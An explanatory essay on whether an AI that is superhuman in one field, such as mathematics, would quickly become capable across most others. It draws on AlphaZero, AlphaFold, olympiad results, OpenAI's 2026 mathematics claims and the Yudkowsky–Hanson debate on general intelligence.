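# Would an AI that is superhuman in one field quickly become capable in most others?

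## What is a superhuman specialist, and in what ways could it become broad?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperform every human at one kind of task. Stockfish plays chess better than any grandmaster, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. Neither program can draft a lease or process a request for one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, attempt almost any task a user can put into words, doing some very well and others badly.

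A field is a group of tasks that share knowledge, methods and standards of success, such as chess, contract law or protein chemistry. A superhuman specialist is a system that is better than every human in one field but below expert level in most others. Widening is the spread of at least expert-level ability from one field to most cognitive fields, meaning those whose work does not need a body. The question is whether widening would follow soon after a system becomes superhuman in one field.

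Suppose, as a running example, that a system proves theorems better than any living mathematician, and its owners ask it to do physics, law and laboratory biology. This is hypothetical but plausible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists among recent AI results a proof about a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. It also lists a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof line by line. Results like these do not by themselves show that an AI is better than every mathematician in every branch of the subject.

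### Depth and breadth

Depth is how well a system performs in a field, and breadth is how many fields it performs well in. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) combines the two in a grid. The rows are levels of performance. The columns separate narrow systems, which have a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

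| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | ChatGPT, as of 2023 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant | none by September 2023 |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker | none by September 2023 |
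| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | none by September 2023 |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none by September 2023 |

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues would measure English writing only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, an Expert rating in law means outperforming 90% of lawyers, which is much harder than outperforming 90% of the general public.

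A rating in the general column records the minimum level a system reaches on most tasks, so it doesn't show whether the system does much better on a few. A language model could be the best mathematician in the world and still be rated Emerging if it did most other things no better than an unskilled person. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high, though probably below 100%.

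The placements are rough. Genewein and colleagues call AlphaGo superhuman, but the grid has it one level lower. The empty cells also reflect a judgement from 2023, and models have improved a lot since. Even so, Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level AGI, which still fits a deep and uneven system.

Sorting systems into just narrow and general is probably too coarse. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates breadth on a scale from G.0 to G.5. AlphaGo gets G.1 because it masters one task and cannot transfer that ability even to closely related ones. Waymo's driverless car gets G.2 because it handles a set of related tasks. The language models ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get G.3 because they work across several domains that make different cognitive demands. A G.4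 system operates successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains. On this scale, a superhuman specialist would become broad by reaching G.4 and performing at expert level across those domains.

### Closed specialists and general models with a specialty

The mathematical system in the example could be a closed specialist or a general model with a specialty. A closed specialist is built for one field and has no ability outside it, like a program that takes in formal statements and outputs proofs. A general model with a specialty is broadly trained, superhuman in one field, and weaker but still somewhat capable in others. It might do physics respectably, write like an inconsistent law student, and recite laboratory protocols but be poor at judging which ones will work.

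*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) describes a "specialized generalist", the nearest published idea to a general model with a specialty. The paper sets a lower bar, requiring the system to beat 90% of human experts in at least one domain and at least match an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks. It adds a "Broad" column to the grid, between narrow and general, and divides it into stages: expertise in one domain, then competence in about 20% of typical tasks, then proficiency in about 90%. The 20% figure comes from the 80/20 rule of thumb (a fifth of the skills should handle most everyday situations), so it is a guess about how tasks cluster, not a measurement.

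A closed specialist is harder to broaden than a general model. Zhang and colleagues describe narrow AI as needing a new model for each new task. The theorem prover has no way to represent a contract or read a court's opinion. To turn it into a lawyer, engineers would have to start almost from scratch, and it is debatable whether the result would still be the same system. The general model can already read a legal question and produce an answer. The answer may not be good, but developers have several ways to improve it.

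### How developers train a general model

The first, broad stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. At each step, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The procedure then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty. Since the text comes from nearly every field, the model learns something about each.

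Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model tries tasks, and the procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. RL needs a training environment, made up of tasks, tools and a scoring rule. For mathematics, that could be a list of unproved statements, a copy of Lean, and one point for each proof that passes Lean's check. No human needs to have solved the problems, which is one reason RL can make a model better than the people whose writing it learned from. According to Genewein and colleagues, over the past year the later stages of training, often made up of synthetic RL tasks and carefully selected data, have started to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use.

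Distillation means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of one or more others. A developer with separate mathematics and law models could use it to combine them. It also works across generations, where one model uses a lot of computation to find good answers and the next learns to give those answers directly. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for board games, improved through repeated rounds of this process.

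When training ends, developers normally freeze the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A mathematics model that then answers a thousand legal questions gets no better at law, although retrieved documents and tools can help it with a particular case. So most present systems become broad only when someone trains a new version. Researchers are working on models that keep learning in use, and if they succeed, a model could become broader without a new version being trained.

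### Four routes to breadth

The easiest route, if it works, is transfer, a change in performance in one field that results from training in another. Transfer can be positive or negative. Of the three new fields, physics looks like the best candidate because so much of it is mathematics, though no theorem determines which equations describe a given material. In law, a habit of careful step-by-step argument might carry over, but training in mathematics would not teach the model a particular jurisdiction's precedents. In biology, it would help somewhat with statistics and experimental design. Transfer alone would make the model broad only if fields share a large part of what makes a practitioner good, and the model holds that part in a form it can use elsewhere.

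Developers can also train the system in further fields, one after another. The superhuman result may contribute very little here, since the developers do much the same work that they would do on a mediocre model. This approach assumes that each field will yield a usable training environment and that training in new fields will not reduce ability in the old ones. Mathematics is unusually well suited to such training because proofs can be checked. Parts of physics come close, since where a good simulator exists, as Genewein and colleagues note, developers can produce more training data just by running more computers. Law is harder because lawyers disagree about what makes a good brief, and a verdict may take years to arrive. In laboratory biology, the growth rate of cells limits how quickly experiments can produce data.

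The third possibility is copying. The owner of a digital system can duplicate it exactly and run as many copies as the hardware allows. Several AI agents that divide a task and exchange results form a multi-agent system. Ten thousand copies of the mathematical system would do an enormous amount of mathematics, but they would all have the same gaps in contract law. Copying can make the system broad only if organising the copies makes up for what each one lacks, for instance by having some look up statutes while others check the argument. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question whether a group of identical models gains much in this way. They also observe that specialisation in today's AI teams is often superficial, because it consists of giving one generalist model different instructions. The owner could instead train some copies on law and others on biology, but that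 relies on all the same assumptions as the training route.

The remaining route is for the specialist to help with AI research and development that produces a broader successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when it is repeated. The mathematical system might devise a better training algorithm, and the next model might then learn more law from the same library. This route works only if the specialist's skill extends to AI research (or AI research is its specialty) and a shortage of good ideas is what limits the research. The second condition is doubtful. Genewein and colleagues stress that AI is not an "armchair science", because even fully automated researchers must run large experiments and wait for them to finish. They also name evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers. A system that is weak in law can't easily judge whether its successor is any stronger,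 so the test has to come from somewhere else.

A developer could use all four routes at once, and progress on one could speed up another. Genewein and colleagues expect similar compounding among the pathways they study, but those pathways start from a system that already matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. A specialist that is weak in most other fields would have to reach that level first, so their reasoning does not directly apply to it.

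### What counts as broad, and what counts as fast

People who agree on all of the above can still disagree about widening because they have different targets in mind. Widening here means reaching the expert target, which is expert level in most cognitive fields (the Expert row of the general column). The superhuman target is superhuman level in all cognitive fields, often called artificial superintelligence (ASI). Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for ASI, requiring it to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. They place a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks somewhere between AGI and ASI. An argument that the mathematical system would soon match good lawyers and biologists therefore doesn't show that it would surpass whole professions.

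Other well-known standards are lower than the expert target. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but most well-educated adults could not argue a patent case. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring an AI on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, relative to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile could reveal a weakness that would hurt the system's performance in many fields. But the sample would contain few molecular biologists, so a high score is weak evidence of expertise in biology.

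A system's breadth could be judged by the tasks it can already do or by those it can learn. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that even humans are general. They prefer to judge a system by its ability to learn, measured by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. On their view, a mathematical system that could master contract law in a week of training deserves credit for that before that training starts. The system has widened, however, only once it performs at expert level in contract law, and its speed of learning determines how soon that happens.

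"Fast" means within about a year of the first superhuman result, rather than several years or decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, larger spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 gives 11.25, which they round down). Developers would therefore have far more effective compute for their next model whether or not anyone had built a superhuman mathematician. If a broad system appeared eleven months after a superhuman result in mathematics, that would count as fast, but the mathematical result might not have contributed to it.

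The starting date, when an AI first becomes superhuman in a field, can also be hard to set. In chess, beating the world champion in a match is a clear test. But a general model's first superhuman result in mathematics could be a single theorem, a competition score, or a lead over specialists in every branch, and these could easily come years apart.

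## What became of earlier superhuman specialists?

The best-documented superhuman specialists are the game programs that DeepMind built between 2016 and 2019. In under four years, the company went from Go alone to sixty games by reusing a training method. But it trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters rather than those of an earlier network. AlphaFold spread in a different way. In programming and mathematics, general models overtook the specialists before anyone had broadened the specialists to other fields.

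### From Go to sixty games

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it through self-play, a form of RL in which a program plays against versions of itself. Each successor worked without something the previous program had needed.

| Program | Date | What DeepMind removed | Games | Training time and result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
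| AlphaGo | March 2016 | nothing yet | Go | beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | human games and hand-made features of the board | Go | after 3 days, beat the version that played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | assumptions that hold only in Go | Go, chess, shogi | passed the champion chess program in 4 hours, the shogi one in under 2, and Lee's opponent in 8 |
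| MuZero | November 2019 | the rules, inside the program's search | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari video games | matched AlphaZero; 12 hours of training for Atari |

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether AlphaGo Zero's rapid progress was evidence for a single general kind of intelligence. Little of AlphaGo Zero's method was specific to Go.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero run the same basic loop, in which only the rules and the encoding of the board are specific to a game. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a guess at the final result, v. Monte Carlo tree search then explores hundreds of continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried. The search produces new move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's first guess, so training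 pushes the network towards them. If z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), AlphaZero's training minimises (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that discourages very large parameters. The logarithmic term penalises poor move predictions in the same way that a language model's training penalises poor word predictions. The improved network then plays more games against itself, and the loop repeats.

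AlphaGo Zero still relied on two facts about Go. The rules stay the same when a player rotates or reflects the board, so the program trained on eight versions of each position. It also assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss. Chess breaks both assumptions, since pawns only move forwards and strong players often draw. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped them and used the same search settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for random noise that they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

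AlphaZero then played 100 games against each of three strong programs. It won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against Elmo (a champion at shogi, or Japanese chess), and beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The training times in the table are a little misleading, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games in parallel. One of those chips would have needed more than two years to generate as many games as all 5,000 did in four hours.

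Silver and colleagues trained separate instances of AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go. All three used the same training method and network design, but a trained shogi network cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. So the method worked across games, while the learned weights were of little use outside the game they were trained on. This doesn't prove that one network couldn't have learned all three games, since Silver and colleagues report no attempt to train one.

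AlphaZero's search needed the rules to work out which moves were legal, what position followed each move and when the game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model. MuZero turns the board or screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state. For each imagined action, it predicts the next hidden state, the immediate reward, the best next move and the eventual result. The hidden state need not resemble a board, as long as those predictions are accurate. MuZero is still given the legal moves in its actual position.

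MuZero's median score across the 57 Atari games was about 20, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester. It beat the previous best program on 42 of them but scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare. Search helped much less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. Schrittwieser and colleagues had to change the input format, the amount of search and part of the training penalty for Atari, and they did not try games with hidden information, such as poker.

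MuZero used about 20 billion frames of experience per Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. The owners of a closed theorem prover could try to reuse its training method in law or laboratory biology, but they would need some substitute for large amounts of cheap, automatically scored practice.

### Weaknesses inside the field

KataGo is an open-source Go program that combines self-play and search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat it. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though they did not play Go well. In their best-known strategy, they get KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the ring, because KataGo doesn't detect the threat until it is too late.

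The attackers had unlimited practice against a fixed opponent, which arguably makes the test unfair, since a human champion might also have exploitable habits if anyone could play millions of games against them. But human experts learned the attack and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. It also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attackers had never trained against, so the weakness is probably not an accident of one training run.

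The weakness has also been hard to fix. Wang and colleagues found that the core of it remained in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In 2024 several of the same researchers tried three defences: training on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three, mostly with variations on the same ring trick.

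KataGo remains far stronger than people in ordinary games. But a system with a superhuman record against ordinary opponents can still make serious mistakes in positions that those opponents rarely create. A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician could likewise have blind spots even within mathematics.

### AlphaFold and its neighbours

AlphaFold is a better example of a specialist that was extended to new tasks. The version that won a blind prediction contest in late 2020 predicted the shape of a single protein chain. DeepMind had trained it on experimentally determined structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been filling since 1971. In October 2021 the company released AlphaFold-Multimer, which it had retrained to predict how several chains fit together. In 2023 it followed with AlphaMissense, a version of AlphaFold fine-tuned (trained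 further) to estimate whether a small change in a protein is likely to cause disease. Some of what the network had learned about shape therefore carried over to a new question.

AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. To add these other molecules, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs had to rebuild part of the system. The old final stage described shapes in terms specific to amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The new one starts from randomly placed atoms and refines their positions, which works for any molecule. The developers also added predictions from the earlier, more specialised AlphaFold-Multimer to the training data, which reduced how often the new model wrongly predicted neat structure in floppy parts of proteins.

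AlphaFold 3 handles all these molecules with one network, whereas chess and Go had separate networks. It beat specialised tools at predicting how proteins bind to drugs and to DNA, but on RNA structures it fell short of the best entry that had help from human experts. The extension worked because the same chemistry governs all the molecules and because the archive already held many of them bound to proteins. Extending the system took about three and a half years, and AlphaFold 3 still can't design an experiment or read a paper. Most of this growth happened within one field or close to it.

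### General models overtake specialists

In 2024 OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares it with o3, a later general model. OpenAI built o1-ioi by giving its general reasoning model o1 more reinforcement learning on programming and adding a strategy that people had designed for the contest. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted from them in turn. It scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of the permitted 50, it would have scored about 362, just enough for a gold medal.

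OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems. It scored about 396, comfortably enough for a gold medal, within the normal limit of 50 submissions. OpenAI sampled only about 1,000 candidates per problem and used a much simpler method to choose among them. o3 had learned to do part of the checking itself, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of a fast one. People had written that kind of check into o1-ioi's strategy.

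This was a retrospective test that OpenAI ran on its own model, and o3 had also had more RL than its predecessor, so generality may not explain the difference. Hand-made strategies are also still useful. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar routine of grouping, ranking and taking turns to get gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. A weaker general model can apparently make up some of the gap this way.

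Mathematics went through a similar change. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, handled only geometry. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems by pairing a language model that suggested extra points and lines with a program that worked out the logical consequences. In July 2024 DeepMind presented AlphaProof, which applied AlphaZero's algorithm to proofs in Lean, with proof steps in place of game moves. AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

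A year later, an experimental OpenAI language model scored 35 of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems. According to The Decoder, it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company contrasted the model with Go and poker programs, which each master one narrow domain. Google DeepMind reached the same score that month with a version of its general model Gemini, and the olympiad's coordinators graded that model's solutions.

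"General-purpose" describes what the model could be used for and doesn't rule out a focus on mathematics during its development. A member of OpenAI's team told Scientific American that he worked in a group called MathGen and described a "mad dash" to get a model ready for the IMO. Still, within twelve months, a system that could also hold a conversation beat the score of two programs built for olympiad problems.

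### The model behind the 2026 manuscripts

OpenAI then turned to open research questions. In May 2026 it announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The company described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. Ten more results came out around the start of August, which OpenAI credited to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" (Willison, 2026).

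OpenAI has been vaguer about the model behind its biggest results. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. It describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and reports record performance on benchmarks, "including mathematics", but doesn't call it general-purpose. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the same model produced them. The model is probably general, since OpenAI compares it with a general model and tests it on more than mathematics. But OpenAI had not released it by late November 2026, so outsiders could not check how well it handles law or biology.

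It is also unsettled whether the model is superhuman in mathematics. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, so most of them led to nothing the company chose to publish. No human mathematician has worked on anything like that scale, but a list of the failures would show the model's range much better. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, though some errors may be serious.

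Even when a proof has been checked in Lean, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a different solution from the one in the paper.

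The model also had a head start from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already worked out the strategy and got as far as a breakdown with a badly behaved external force. The remaining step, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, was to do the same with a smooth force. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Explaining a proof is also part of a mathematician's job, and the model looks well below expert level at that.

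OpenAI started with general models, and one of them, or something close to it, then became extraordinarily good at mathematics. In late October the company claimed further results in computer science and physics, including a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. These results are also theorems, so they show a wider range of mathematics more than a move into new fields. Determining whether mathematical training makes a model better at anything else takes controlled experiments, not headline results.

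### What the record can and cannot support

None of these closed specialists became broad. The Go and chess networks remained limited to their games, and AlphaFold's descendants stayed close to molecular structure. The training methods spread much further. AlphaZero's algorithm reached olympiad mathematics in under seven years, but only after DeepMind had combined it with a language model. There is no precedent for a closed specialist learning to do a lawyer's work within a year.

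General models have a more encouraging history. They passed the specialised systems in contest programming and olympiad mathematics within about a year, which suggests that a developer with a strong general model can quickly add depth in fields where answers are easy to check. This doesn't show that depth in one field brings expert ability in the rest. The first general model with a plausible claim to superhuman mathematics appeared in 2026, too recently to tell whether expert ability in other fields will follow.

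The sample is also small, and most of it comes from DeepMind and OpenAI, which picked problems they thought they could solve and mostly published successes. Games have exact rules and instant scores, and mathematics has similar advantages, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out. Even AlphaFold had decades of laboratory measurements to learn from. These cases give little idea of how long a system would take to learn law. None of the projects set out to turn a game program into an expert in most other fields, so the lack of any example is only weak evidence that it can't be done.

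## Is intelligence one general ability or many separately learned skills?

Whether a superhuman mathematical system would soon be good at law depends partly on what made it good at mathematics. If the main cause was a general ability to learn and plan, it already has much of what a good lawyer needs and mostly lacks the facts. If it instead accumulated an enormous stock of mathematical knowledge and tricks, it would need another stock for law and another for biology.

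Yudkowsky and Hanson have argued about this since 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their early exchanges. "Foom" is their word for a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world combined. Foom is a much stronger claim than widening, since a system could reach expert level in most fields within a year while its competitors did the same. But they disagree about foom largely because they disagree about how general an ability intelligence is, which also matters for widening.

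### The case for a general ability

The argument that an AI superhuman in one field would quickly become capable in others starts with the claim that such expertise requires a general ability to learn and plan. Proving a hard new theorem, for example, takes more than recalling old ones. The prover has to break the problem into parts, try an approach, notice that it is failing and switch to another. The second claim is that other fields require similar work, since lawyers and biologists also work through subgoals and correct their mistakes. So a system with this general ability should be able to use it in law and biology once it has learned the relevant facts.

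The claim about depth is not true of every field. Stockfish is superhuman at chess without any general machinery. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson recalls that people in the 1960s expected a program that could play chess well to be able to do anything. They hadn't appreciated how wide the range of tasks is. Research mathematics probably demands more general machinery than chess does, but people once had the same intuition about chess.

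The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly warns against inferring competence from performance. If a person correctly describes a photo as people playing frisbee in a park, we can safely assume that the person knows roughly how far a frisbee flies and that people don't eat frisbees. A program that produces the same description may know neither. Abilities that usually occur together in humans may not occur together in an AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI systems will mix superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within a single field, as KataGo does in Go. Brilliant proofs are therefore evidence of a general underlying mechanism only if no narrower method could have produced them.

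Yudkowsky's main evidence that such machinery can carry over to new domains is the human species. He and Nate Soares make this argument in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection shaped human brains for ancestral life, in which people rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. People with the same kind of brain later learned physics and built moon rockets. Human genes can't have encoded knowledge of rocketry, so selection for solving ancestral problems must have produced an ability to learn about unfamiliar domains.

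Yudkowsky and Soares compare two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual trips, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited and could help to design another town's streets. A system that had learned something like a map would extend its abilities to new fields more easily than one that had memorised routes. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no mature theory of generality exists, so the practical way to find out which kind of learning a system has done is to test it in a new field.

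*Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?* accepts that intelligence consists of several skills but argues that they overlap substantially. Humans provide some support for this argument, because their abilities can reach far beyond the tasks that shaped them. They are weaker evidence that an AI would become capable in most fields quickly, since people with modern brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone did physics, and no single person has ever been an expert in most fields.

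Yudkowsky (2017) adds evidence from AI in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be treating accumulated human knowledge as a barrier to rapid gains across many domains, but AlphaGo Zero played better without it. Yudkowsky also stresses that Go programs, which had never come close to beating a professional, reached strongly superhuman play in about two years without any AI improving itself.

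Yudkowsky accepts that AlphaGo Zero lacked whatever makes human intelligence general, and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. But humans took centuries to learn the game, and the program surpassed them in three days. He thinks Hanson must also assume that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast learner could not pick up quickly. This assumption is quite plausible for laboratory biology, since nobody can work out from first principles which protocols will fail. It is less plausible for law, because lawyers and judges write so much down.

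### Hanson's many tools

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another good tool. Computer scientists already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and those had not produced anything close to a human-level system. Most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and programmers spend much of their effort managing the complexity. Hanson expects intelligence to be similar, so a system that performed well across the whole economy would probably need thousands of good parts, and a breakthrough in one would not improve most of the others.

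In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, similarly says that evolution packed the human mind with powerful "tricks, hacks, and heuristics".

In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson supports his view with the history of innovation, which is mostly small improvements with an occasional big one. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. From his own years in AI research, he concluded that a system's overall design, or architecture, usually mattered less than the work its builders put into the details. Researchers could test this by varying the architecture and the effort separately. If a better architecture typically improved performance by 10%, it would be useful but not transformative, whereas a hundredfold improvement could let one team suddenly pull far ahead. Hanson says evidence of such large jumps would change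 his mind.

He explains the human case through culture. Chimpanzee and human brains look much the same in fine detail, and modest improvements in watching, copying and speaking may have been enough to let people pass on what they learned. On this account, the moon rocket came more from a huge store of inherited knowledge and the work of many specialists than from any one brain's general ability. Yudkowsky thinks the step from chimpanzee to human brains was itself a major architectural improvement.

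For an AI that can read, the two explanations differ less than they seem to. Human culture took thousands of years to accumulate, but pretraining exposes a model to much of the written record. If the main difference between a mathematician and a lawyer is what they know, as Hanson's view suggests, a general model that specializes in mathematics may already have much of the lawyer's knowledge. It would still lack whatever lawyers learn on the job and never write down.

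Language models provide some evidence for each side. They learned some law in pretraining along with everything else, without developers building a separate module for contract law, which counts against the theory that intelligence consists of many separately improved parts. On the other hand, these models became broad by absorbing human knowledge, whereas AlphaGo Zero succeeded without it. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that today's models may lack an important component of general intelligence and make up for it with massive amounts of practice and memorisation. Hanson's theory has held up better than his 2019 forecast that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much too slow.

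### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) distinguishes intelligence from skill, two things people often confuse. He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skill over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it starts with), its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from these to the tasks. On this definition, skill is only the output of intelligence.

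The distinction matters because developers can raise a model's skill by giving it more practice. Suppose two models draft contracts equally well, but one learned from 1,000 examples and the other needed ten million. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, provided that both started with the same priors. MuZero's high Atari scores took an enormous amount of practice, so they are weak evidence that it would learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. Likewise, the more practice an AI needed to reach a superhuman result in mathematics, the weaker the evidence that it would quickly become capable in other fields.

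A system that needs many attempts to learn a field can still learn it quickly if it can make those attempts quickly. The time it needs is roughly the number of scored attempts required divided by the number it can make in a day. Suppose a model needs 100,000 attempts. In mathematics, these might take about an hour, because a computer can check each proof. In a laboratory that runs 100 experiments a day, they would take nearly three years. If the model needed only a tenth as many attempts, it would save about an hour in mathematics, but the laboratory work would shrink to 100 days. The kind of efficiency Chollet describes is therefore most valuable in fields where a system can make few attempts a day.

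Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks apply his definition of intelligence through puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence. If so, inferring broad ability from a high ARC-AGI score would repeat the old mistake of inferring it from skill at chess.

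Another possibility is that people have both a general ability to learn and many separate skills. A contributor to *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online discussion, suggests that the closest thing to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module", which would generate specialised modules for particular domains but would not be intelligent by itself. For most present AI systems, the developer's training process largely plays this role, and the system that users see is one of its products. A company might then be able to produce an AI that excels at law soon after one that excels at mathematics, even though the mathematical system itself could not learn law.

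### Are humans general at all?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, go further than Hanson and deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They argue that evolution made people very good at the things they needed to survive, such as seeing, moving and planning, and that people mistake these abilities for generality because they can't perceive their own blind spots. In chess, for example, many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player in history, but it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. They conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest.

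Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis makes the weaker claim that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and in his view a brain could similarly learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data.

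Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans have neither kind of ability. Even if brains resemble Turing machines in principle, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

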